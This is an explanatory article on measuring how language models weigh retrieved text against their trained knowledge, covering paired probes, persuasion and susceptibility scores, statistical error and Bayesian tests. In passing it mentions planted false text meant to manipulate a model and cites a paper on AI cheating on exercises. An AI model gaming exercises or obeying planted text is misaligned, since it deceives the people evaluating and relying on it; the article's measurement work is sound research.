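# How language models weigh retrieved text against what they already believe, and how answers with and without retrieval measure it

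## What a model believes before retrieval, and what retrieval adds

A large language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of documents, and training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that produce the predictions. The weights come to hold a good deal of factual knowledge, so a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will usually continue with "Budapest" without consulting a source. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines it as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. When researchers write that a model "believes" something, they mean that it gives that answer dependably, without claiming that it has an inner life.

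Many assistants built on these models also search the web before answering. The search adds passages to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes, so the model can draw on both those passages and what it already believes. The two sources often agree, but when they don't, a reader can't tell from the answer alone which one it came from. The usual way to find out is to ask the question twice, once with the retrieved text and once without.

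### From question to answer

The name for this arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked out the five or ten passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A second network, the generator, read the question joined to a passage and wrote an answer. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer, the system computed

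p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the retrieved passages. The retriever supplies p(z | x), the weight a passage gets for this question. The generator supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of an answer given the question and that passage. Parametric knowledge enters through the generator's factor, because nothing forces the generator to copy from z. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system got 11.8% right even where no retrieved passage held the answer. Those answers must have come at least partly from the weights, perhaps with a clue from the passages.

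Lewis and colleagues also tested how much the retrieved passages affected the output. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed holders between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", with the system retrieving first from a 2016 snapshot of Wikipedia and then from a 2018 one. When the snapshot and the leader came from the same year, the system named the leader correctly about 70% of the time. With the 2018 snapshot it named the 2016 leader in only 12% of cases, and with the 2016 snapshot it named the 2018 leader in 4%. Replacing the snapshot therefore changed the answers without retraining. The test didn't include a run without retrieval, so it doesn't show what prior belief about the leaders, if any, the passages had to override.

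Current commercial systems let the model decide whether to search. According to Google's developer documentation, an application sends the user's prompt to the Gemini model, which judges whether a search could improve the answer. If so, the model writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results, and returns an answer with citations attached to parts of the text. Anthropic's system is similar. In its basic form, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, every search result goes into the model's context window, the text the model can read at once. A passage of retrieved text in the context window is called a snippet.

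Parametric knowledge can therefore affect whether a model searches at all. Anthropic lists recent events and scores among the things that prompt its Claude models to search, and established facts among the things they answer directly. "Who are the world champions?" could fit either category, and a model that treats the answer as an established fact won't search, so it will have no snippet to weigh. Newer versions of the search tool also let the model write code that filters the results before they reach the context window. Experimenters can better isolate the effect of a snippet by skipping the search and putting the text directly in the prompt.

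### The World Cup example

A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that a model may not know of events after its cutoff. This can matter from the day a model is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a training cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026 for that model.

Between those dates, on July 19, 2026, Spain beat Argentina in the final of the men's football World Cup, taking the title Argentina had held since 2022 (PBS News, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*, 2026). Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the match to illustrate how a fact stored in a model's weights can become outdated, and it serves well as a running example.

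Suppose an experimenter asks a model with a June 2026 cutoff who the world champions are, with nothing retrieved, and it answers "Argentina". This is its ungrounded answer, which papers also call the closed-book answer or the prior answer. The experimenter then asks the same question with a snippet in the prompt stating that Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 final. The model's response to this prompt is its grounded answer. The two answers, with all else held fixed, make a paired probe. "Grounded" here means only that the prompt contained retrieved text, whether or not the answer relies on it.

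The model has deferred to the snippet if its grounded answer is "Spain", and discounted it if the answer is still "Argentina". The snippet can also have a partial effect. In a hypothetical case, the probability that the model assigns to "Argentina" drops from 95% to 60%, but the printed answer stays the same. A score computed from probabilities would register this drop, which the printed answer alone doesn't show.

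A disagreement like this between the snippet and the ungrounded answer is a conflict. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause, so this example is typical. It is also an easy case, since anyone can check who won.

### What the model held, what moved it, and whether it was right

What a model tends to answer before retrieval, how much weight it gives a snippet in its prompt, and whether its final answer is correct are three different things, though they are easy to confuse. Each can change while the other two stay the same.

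Before retrieval, a model favors one answer over another (Argentina over France), more or less firmly. It might answer "Argentina" however the question is worded, or only for some wordings. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it across several phrasings and also rejects the contrary answer. They regard the set of answers that pass as a conservative lower bound on what the model believes.

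*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) further divides firmness into strength and uniqueness. Strength is how often the fact appeared in the model's training data, and the paper uses monthly views of Wikipedia pages as a proxy. Uniqueness is how consistently the weights encode the fact, and the proxy is how rarely editors revise the matching entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The World Cup title should be high on strength and low on uniqueness, because a great many pages mention it but older ones name other holders. Augenstein calls contradictory versions of a fact within the weights intra-memory conflict.

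The weight a model gives a snippet shows only in the difference between its answers with and without the snippet. For example, a model trained late in 2026 might already answer "Spain" without retrieval, and answer "Spain" again when given the report of the final. A model that ignored the snippet would have given the same answer, so agreement with the snippet is not on its own evidence that the model deferred to it.

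A model with no stored answer can appear to defer strongly to the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues placed false statements in the prompts of 31 models and counted how often each model kept to the answer from its training. Some small models almost never did so when asked who wrote a given book. But several of these models could not name a single author correctly even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer to give up.

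If a snippet doesn't change the answer, the reason is also unclear. The model may hold an unusually firm belief on that question, or it may give little weight to snippets in general. Asking one question with and without a snippet can't distinguish these explanations. Doing so takes many questions on which the model's beliefs vary in firmness.

A model can be right or wrong whether it defers to retrieved text or discounts it. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRB* that when a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training, a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the retrieved text or recalled the fact. They built 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and tested eight models on them with and without retrieval. On the questions with a true premise and evidence in English, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 41.9% correctly without retrieval and 84.9% with five retrieved documents.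 Meta's Llama-4-Scout rose from 8.5% to 76%. Although the scores with retrieval are close, nearly all of Llama's correct answers needed the documents, while up to half of GPT-5's were to questions it could already answer. For those questions, the score with retrieval alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 deferred to the documents.

*Primary Bias*, by the search-marketing firm Dejan, uses that term for a model's confidence in something before retrieval. Dejan's *Grounding Bias* is about how far the model then defers to retrieved sources or discounts them. Researchers instead use the term "context-memory conflict" for any disagreement between the prompt and the model's weights, however the model resolves it.

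### Four cases

The ungrounded answer can be right or wrong, and so can the snippet. With Spain as the true champions, the combinations look like this:

| Ungrounded answer | Snippet | If the model defers | If the model discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ("Spain") | Right: a report of Spain's win | Right | Right |
| Right ("Spain") | Wrong: a 2023 page calling Argentina the reigning champions | Wrong | Right |
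| Wrong ("Argentina") | Right: a report of Spain's win | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong ("Argentina") | Wrong: an invented report that France won | Wrong | Wrong |

The 2023 page was accurate when it was written, but a snippet can mislead if the search engine returns an out-of-date page. The model's prior answer can also match the page's error. If a model answers "Argentina" and then reads that page, there is no conflict between the two, and the model will probably become more confident in the wrong answer.

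A model that always defers to its snippets can be no more accurate than they are, and one that always discounts them gains nothing from searching. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ungrounded answer is right for 60% of questions and the snippet for 80%, independently of each other. Always deferring would score 80%, and always discounting would score 60%. A model that picked the right source whenever at least one was right would score 92%, since both would be wrong for only 8% of questions (0.4 × 0.2). No real model chooses that well, but better judgement could add up to 12 points over always deferring.

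Do and colleagues sorted their results similarly. For questions with a true premise, GPT-5 scored 96.9% where it knew the answer and retrieval succeeded ("Redundant" in their terms), 87.9% where it knew the answer and retrieval failed ("Resilience"), 84.4% where only retrieval succeeded ("Augmentation") and 53.7% where neither did ("Hopeless"). The last figure looks too high, and Do and colleagues suggest that other documents also contained the answer, or enough to help the model work it out or recall it.

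Retrieval failed in that study when the search missed documents known to contain the answer, not when a snippet was false. So the 87.9% shows steadiness when the retrieved text is missing or irrelevant, which is a milder test than a page naming the wrong champions. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses a similar four-way split in which the retrieved text itself can be wrong. It trains models to fall back on their own knowledge when that knowledge is reliable. On questions the model could answer unaided, the method beat a comparison model, also trained with retrieved text, by 22.89% on average when the text was wrong. Ordinary training with retrieval evidently left the comparison model too likely to abandon a correct answer.

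Whether a model should favour the prompt or its memory also depends on what the user wants. Fouilhé and colleagues think that new information in the prompt should usually prevail, unless it is false text that someone has planted to manipulate the model. Sun and colleagues also consider the task. A model asked to summarise a document should report the document's content even where it is mistaken, but should rely on memory when asked for its own knowledge.

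They tested this with multiple-choice questions and passages that agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model believes that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made them, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity did, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sometimes followed passages it was told to ignore and sometimes failed to follow passages it was told to rely on. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it kept to its belief 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% if the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% if the passage offered a plausible alternative. When told to rely on the passage alone, it did about 31 points worse if the passage was absurd than if it agreed with the model's belief. A single figure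 for how much the model relies on its sources would therefore describe it badly.

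## How paired probes are built and scored

Most of the work in building a paired probe is making the snippet the only difference between the two runs. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) keeps the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules fixed and changes only the evidence the model receives.

### Asking without retrieval

The experimenter switches off search, opens a fresh conversation and asks, "Who are the men's football world champions?" They repeat the question many times because a model usually draws its answer at random from several possible ones. Suppose the model answers "Argentina" 80% of the time, "Spain" 10% and something else 10%. The experimenter takes the most frequent answer, "Argentina", as the ungrounded answer.

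The spread of answers shows how firmly the model holds that answer. A common measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each answer. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if three answers are equally likely. For the shares above, it is 0.64 nats. Different phrasings of one answer would inflate the figure, so the work that Augenstein describes uses semantic entropy, which first groups answers that mean the same thing.

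If each run asks the question only once, two answers drawn with these shares will differ at least 34% of the time (1 − 0.8² − 0.1² − 0.1²), even if neither prompt contains a snippet. Taking the most frequent of several answers removes most of this noise. In a batch of five, "Argentina" comes up three or more times in 94% of cases. Doing the whole ungrounded run twice and counting the differences measures the noise directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples of the same model. If 8% of answers change between two runs without snippets, a 10% change with snippets is little evidence that the snippets had an effect.

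The ungrounded run also separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) did this for a small model on 1,386 test items, each with a correct and a misleading candidate answer. Without documents, the model gave the correct candidate on 175 items, the misleading one on 34, and neither on 1,131. The other 46 were ambiguous. So on most items the model showed no prior answer that a document could override. The paper calls the check "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge", since the model might still give the answer if the question were worded differently.

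### Fixing the snippets and asking again

The experimenter notes which answer each passage supports and saves the passages in order, because search results change from day to day. Passages can be used as the search engine returns them or edited to create conflicts. Unedited passages are more realistic but yield few conflicts. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in retrieved text and that artificial datasets exaggerate their influence. If one passage in twenty disagrees with the model, 1,000 questions will produce only about 50 usable conflicts.

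The second run asks the same questions with the snippets added, using the same settings and the same number of repeats. Keeping the wording identical is hard because prompts with documents usually include an instruction. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked each question with and without a document, and their standard prompt for the document run began, "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." That sentence may itself push the model towards the document, so the difference between the runs reflects both the instruction and the snippet. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that even unrelated text can disturb an answer, so a third run with an unrelated passage is a useful control.

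Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how far the model strays from its most likely next word. At temperature zero, a model that gives "Argentina" a 55% chance looks as certain as one that gives it 95%, and a snippet that shifts the first model slightly can appear to have reversed its answer. Miller works through a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Temperature zero rounds every chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Asking each question more times cannot reduce this variance.

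### Matching each answer to a source

The scorer classifies each grounded answer by whether it matches the ungrounded answer, the snippet, or neither. Some replies need a rule agreed in advance. For example, "Argentina won in 2022, but Spain are the current champions" names both teams, and a program that only looks for "Argentina" will misclassify it.

Strict text matching can misclassify a model's replies, as Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and asked the model whom the country had fought. They then used a strict text match to sort the replies into original, substitute and other. When they read 40 of the "other" replies by hand, 7.5% were the original answer in different words ("the astros"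 for "the Houston Astros") and 12.5% were the substitute in different words ("Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam"). Another 47.5% appeared nowhere in the passage. In a separate test, they replaced the answer only with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and 40% of the "other" replies were the original answer. A large "other" category may therefore reflect a poor matching rule rather than a model that gave neither answer.

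Some answers match neither the model's original answer nor the document because the model compromised between the two. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o dated a congressman's appointment as a committee chairman to 1975 when it had no document. The true year was 1976. Given a document altered to read 1987, it answered 1977, which is two years closer to the document's date than its original answer.

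### Counting scores

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the snippet agrees with the model's ungrounded answer on 60. The model repeats that answer on 57 of them and says something else on 3. On the other 40, the snippet conflicts with the ungrounded answer. The model follows the snippet on 20 of these, keeps its ungrounded answer on 12 and gives neither answer on 8. Three scores summarise these results.

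The flip rate is the share of questions on which the grounded answer differs from the ungrounded one:

(20 + 8 + 3) / 100 = 31%

The context preference rate is the share of conflicts in which the grounded answer matches the snippet:

20 / 40 = 50%

The memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, is the share that keep the original answer among replies that match either source. With p_o for the share giving the original answer and p_s for the share giving the substitute,

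M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s) = 12 / (12 + 20) = 37.5%

The flip rate is the easiest measure to compute but the hardest to interpret. In 11 of the 31 flips, the model switched to an answer that the snippet didn't contain. The rate also depends on how many conflicts the test includes, and it is 70% on the 40 conflicts alone.

The context preference rate must be restricted to conflicts. Over all 100 questions, the grounded answer matches the snippet 77 times, but in 57 of those the model would have given the same answer without the snippet. Wu and colleagues define the rate more loosely, as the proportion of responses that align with the document. In one of their illustrations, GPT-4o is marked as preferring a document that confirms an Olympic speed-skating time, even though it gave the same time without the document.

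The memorization ratio leaves out answers that match neither the model's original answer nor the retrieved text. A model that keeps its answer in 40% of conflicts and follows the text in 40% therefore scores 50%, as does a model that does each in 5% and gives unrelated answers in the other 90%. Leaving these answers out can change which model looks more deferential. On the questions in *ClashEval* where only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the retrieved text more often than Llama-3 did, 60.8% of the time against 52.9%. But Llama-3 gave neither answer 26.3% of the time, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o. The memorization ratio is therefore 28% for Llama-3 and 35% for GPT-4o, which makes Llama-3 look more deferential. Reporting all three bins avoids this problem with no extra work.

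Longpre and colleagues' ratio also differs from a paired probe because its "original answer" came from a run with the unaltered passage, not from a run with no passage. They kept only the questions that the model got right in that run. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's own training set but 1.5% on questions whose answers hadn't appeared there. The model may have given the passage more weight on unfamiliar questions, or it may simply have had no stored answer to give instead. Keeping only correctly answered questions also excludes every case in which the model was wrong and the snippet could have corrected it.

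*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) made the same kind of substitution in every snippet supplied to a model and found that the memorization ratio fell as the number of snippets rose. A ratio measured with one snippet therefore can't be compared directly with a ratio measured with twenty.

Many evaluations report only accuracy, which, as the scores of GPT-5 and Llama-4-Scout showed, needs a run without retrieval beside it. Xia adds a further run in which the model sees only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer, and computes

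(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Here S_c is the score with the documents being tested, S_no the score with none and S_oracle the score with the marked passages alone. If two systems each gain 0.30 from their documents, but the marked passages would have gained one 0.40 and the other 0.80, the first has recovered 75% of the available benefit and the second 37.5%. The ratio has no meaning if the marked passages don't help, as can happen when the model already knows the answers. It also assumes that the evidence is correct, so it doesn't measure how well a model resists incorrect evidence.

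### Scores based on probabilities

Counting misses any shift in probability that leaves the printed answer unchanged. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare the whole distribution over answers instead. For a question q, a snippet c and possible answers a, their persuasion score is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

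with the sum running over all answers. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p(A | c, q) || p(A | q)), a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For each answer it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the snippet made that answer, then averages these using the probabilities after the snippet. The score is zero if the snippet changes nothing. It has no fixed ceiling, and grows large when a snippet makes the model favour an answer that it would hardly ever have given.

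In the World Cup example, a report of Spain's win changes the probabilities from 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.10 for Argentina, 0.85 for Spain and 0.05 for anything else:

0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10)
= −0.208 + 1.819 − 0.035 ≈ 1.58 nats

A snippet that confirms Argentina as champions changes them to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02:

0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10)
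= 0.163 − 0.036 − 0.032 ≈ 0.09 nats

In the second case, the printed answer stays "Argentina", so there is no flip, but the score still reflects the model's increased confidence in an outdated answer. Neither figure shows whether the answer moved as far as it should have, which depends on how reliable the snippet is.

The score also doesn't measure which way a snippet pushes the model. Suppose a third snippet, a vague remark about a Spanish triumph, leaves Argentina at 0.65 and raises Spain to 0.25. Its persuasion score is 0.09 nats, the same as for the snippet that confirmed Argentina, although it pushed the model the opposite way. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this with a targeted persuasion score. The experimenter names a target answer, and the score is the model's distance from that target before the snippet minus its distance after. In the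 simplest version, this equals the change in the target's probability, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

| Prompt | Argentina | Spain | Other | Flip? | Persuasion score | Targeted score (target: Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Report of Spain's win | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Yes | 1.58 nats | +0.75 |
| Page confirming Argentina | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No | 0.09 nats | −0.07 |
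| Vague remark about Spain | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | No | 0.09 nats | +0.15 |

A second version takes into account how far apart the answers are, as with ratings from 0 to 9. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine favourable and one hostile, and asked for a rating. The hostile review shifted the model's distribution over ratings down more when it came first or last than when it was in the middle. The printed ratings alone didn't show this pattern.

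The susceptibility score belongs to a question and not to a snippet. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts, each weighted by its probability p(c):

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q)

If the report of Spain's win and the page confirming Argentina were the only two contexts and equally likely, the average would be (1.58 + 0.09) / 2, or about 0.84 nats. The higher the score, the more the model's answer to this question depends on what it reads.

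Susceptibility scores from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same baseline. In Du and colleagues' mathematics, the baseline p(A | q) is the model's average distribution over all contexts. The susceptibility score then equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer, and it can't exceed the entropy of the answers. A paired probe uses the ungrounded distribution as its baseline, which can differ a good deal from the average. Averaging the answer distributions for the two snippets gives 0.525 for Argentina, 0.44 for Spain and 0.035 for other answers. The susceptibility score is 0.44 nats when measured from that average and 0.84 nats when measured from the ungrounded distribution.

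### How well the probability scores hold up

Du and colleagues tested their scores on six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's old university, from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they used 50 real entities, 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and 600 short contexts. Some contexts stated an answer plainly ("The capital of {entity} is {answer}"), some added a word like "definitely", and some denied the answer. They asked about each relation using two open questions and two yes-or-no questions.

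If the persuasion score measures what it should, contexts that persuade the model should score higher than contexts that leave its answer unchanged. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this difference was statistically significant for 59% of the open queries but only 34% of the yes-no ones. Du and colleagues call the gap surprising and suggest that when only "Yes" and "No" are available, single words may sway the model regardless of meaning. For example, "not" in the context may make "No" more likely whatever the sentence denies. Even for open queries, the result is moderate. It supports using the score to compare large groups of contexts, but a single score is weak evidence that a particular context persuaded the model.

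In a rougher test of the susceptibility score, susceptibility was low where a model nearly always kept its original answer, as expected. Where the model usually changed its answer, susceptibility could be high or low, because a model that was unsure to begin with can change its answer without much change in its uncertainty. The invented entities provide another check, since a model can't have learned anything about them. Susceptibility was significantly higher for them than for the real entities in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and in 61 with yes-no questions. Both scores varied little between random samples of contexts. Rewording the question had little effect on the yes-no results but more on the open ones, where "The capital of Slovenia is" allows many more continuations than a direct question does.

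One shortcut affects all these figures. Du and colleagues used only the probability of the next token, the word or word fragment the model would write first, because calculating the probability of every possible answer would take too much computing. This works for "Spain" against "Argentina", but fails when two answers begin alike, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do, or when the model opens with "The current champions are". Nguyen and colleagues used the same shortcut and report the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues' score also needs a list of possible answers prepared in advance, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than free text.

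### When the model gives no probabilities

Anyone can download Pythia and read its probabilities, but most commercial services don't provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned the logarithms of token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, requests for log probabilities are ignored, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

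A short list of probabilities is still useful. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on AI cheating on exercises, adds up the probabilities of the different ways of writing an answer, such as with and without a leading space, and counts an answer missing from the list as zero. This gives a cautious lower estimate, provided that the service hasn't rescaled the listed probabilities to add up to one. If the service has rescaled them or returns none, the paper instead asks the model repeatedly and counts how often each answer appears.

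Counting sampled answers estimates a model's probabilities reasonably well. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) compared sampled estimates with the true next-token probabilities of OLMo-7B, an open model. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample per prompt, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) also found answer frequencies a workable substitute for probabilities in telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the estimate for any single question is still rough. If 16 of 20 replies are "Argentina", the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Fighting Fire with Fire* also uses, puts the true share between 56% and 94%. With 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

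Small samples cause a more serious problem for the persuasion score. An answer with a true probability of 10% has about a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 tries. If "Spain" never appears in the ungrounded run, its estimated probability is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the score becomes infinite. One remedy is to add a small amount to every count. Another is to use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses to score how far one model's arguments shift another's beliefs. It averages the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, so it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On this scale, the report of Spain's win scores 0.33 and the page confirming Argentina scores 0.03.

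Models that reason before answering need repeated runs even if the service reveals probabilities. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that each chain of reasoning produces its own distribution over final answers. Once the model has written "Spain won the 2026 final, so", the next word is nearly certain, but its probability describes only that chain. Measuring how the model tends to answer the question requires averaging over many chains.

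### Measuring the uncertainty question by question

Even if the scoring is reliable, the difference between the runs could be luck. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without snippets and 140 with them, a gain of 10 percentage points. If we treat the runs as two unrelated tests, the standard error of the gain is 4.7 points, and its 95% interval is about 1 to 19 points.

That wastes information, because the same questions appear in both runs. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question first, s_with,i − s_without,i for question i, and then computing the standard error of those differences:

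SE = √( Var(s_with − s_without) / n )

Suppose 30 questions went from wrong to right, 10 went from right to wrong, and 160 didn't change. The standard error is now 3.1 points, and the interval runs from 4 to 16. Some questions are hard in both runs and others are easy in both, and subtracting question by question cancels that variation. Miller writes mainly about comparing two models, but also lists competing prompts among the comparisons the method suits, which includes comparing a prompt with a snippet to one without.

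Asking each question more than once reduces the noise further. In Miller's illustration, with question difficulty spread evenly, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually outweighs the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging lowered that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

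The question must be the unit of analysis. If an experimenter tries five wordings of each of 200 questions, the 1,000 results aren't independent, since a model that firmly believes the answer is Argentina will probably give it for all five wordings. Treating the results as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √5, about 2.2. The same applies when several snippets are tested on one question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error that allowed for the grouping was about three times the naive one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and grouped formulas to comparisons of more than two models.

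For ratios, resampling is often simpler than a formula. The experimenter draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and does this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, so all the wordings of a question stay together. Resampling is especially useful for the memorization ratio, because the number of replies in its denominator changes from sample to sample. If most replies match neither source, the ratio may be based on a few dozen answers out of several hundred, and its interval will be wide.

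## How far an answer should move: tests against Bayes' rule

A news agency's match report should move a model's answer further than a fan's rumour, but a persuasion score doesn't account for the quality of the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence, specifies how far each should move the answer.

### The likelihood ratio behind a shift

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning one answer's probability divided by another's. For a snippet c,

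P(Spain | c) / P(Argentina | c) = [P(Spain) / P(Argentina)] × [P(c | Spain) / P(c | Argentina)]

The posterior odds, on the left, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable the snippet would be if Spain were champions with how probable it would be if Argentina were. A snippet that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged, however confident its wording.

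In the running example, the prior odds of Spain against Argentina were 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. After the report of Spain's win, they were 0.85/0.10, or 8.5. Dividing the new odds by the prior odds gives an implied ratio of 68, so the model's odds shifted as if the report were 68 times more likely to appear if Spain are champions than if Argentina are. The page confirming Argentina and the vague remark about a Spanish triumph had the same persuasion score, but the page's implied ratio is about 4 in Argentina's favour and the remark's is about 3 in Spain's.

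Whether 68 is reasonable depends on the source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the ratio that a source's reliability justifies. Let r be the chance that the source names the right answer. Let ν be the chance that it names Spain, given that Argentina are champions and the source has made a mistake. Then

likelihood ratio = r / [(1 − r) · ν]

If every such mistake would name Spain, ν is 1, and only a source that is right 98.6% of the time justifies a ratio of 68. If mistakes were spread evenly over the 47 other teams in the tournament, a source that is right 59% of the time would justify the same ratio, because a mistaken source would rarely name Spain.

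Real mistakes are less evenly spread across the answers. Many pages about the champions are wrong because they are out of date, and those pages name Argentina. A page naming Spain is therefore strong evidence, while a page naming Argentina is weak evidence, because many such pages would remain after a Spanish win. Suppose 95% of pages would name Argentina if Argentina still held the title, and 50% would if Spain had just taken it. The ratio of those two probabilities is only 1.9, about half of what the model's shift implied.

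Models seem to judge source reliability poorly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tells a model that a named source has given a certain answer, then asks what the model thinks now. One version of the prompt gives a Bayesian procedure, with larger updates for more reliable sources. According to Jhang's summary of the main result in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

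A second report adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If two reporters each watched the final and each report has a ratio of 68, the ratios multiply, and the odds rise to 0.125 × 68 × 68 = 578. But if the second report copied the first, it would name Spain whoever had won. Its ratio, given the first report, is 1, and the odds stay at 8.5. A model that treats the copy as independent evidence moves from about 89% to 99.8% confidence (leaving other teams aside), even though both reports come from one reporter's work.

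In the models that Kawada and Kellis measured, a second message added less than the first, and the order of the messages affected the result. Neither should happen when the sources are independent. Kawada and Kellis's fitted formula applies the same discount to the second message whether it is independent or a copy, so it gives too little weight to an independent message and too much to a copy.

### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

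Snippets don't come with likelihoods, so some researchers take them from the model. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use token probabilities. In one of their items, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They measured the probability the model gave each author before and after the remark, and the probability it gave the remark once the speaker had named each author. The ratio of the remark's two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the shift in log-odds that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own probabilities. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between this expected shift and the actual one, which they calculated over 6,460 comparisons.

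The coefficient was positive for every model and generally rose with size. It was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. It also rose significantly with scores on four of six common benchmarks. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and weren't trained as chat assistants, so the result may not apply to today's web-search systems.

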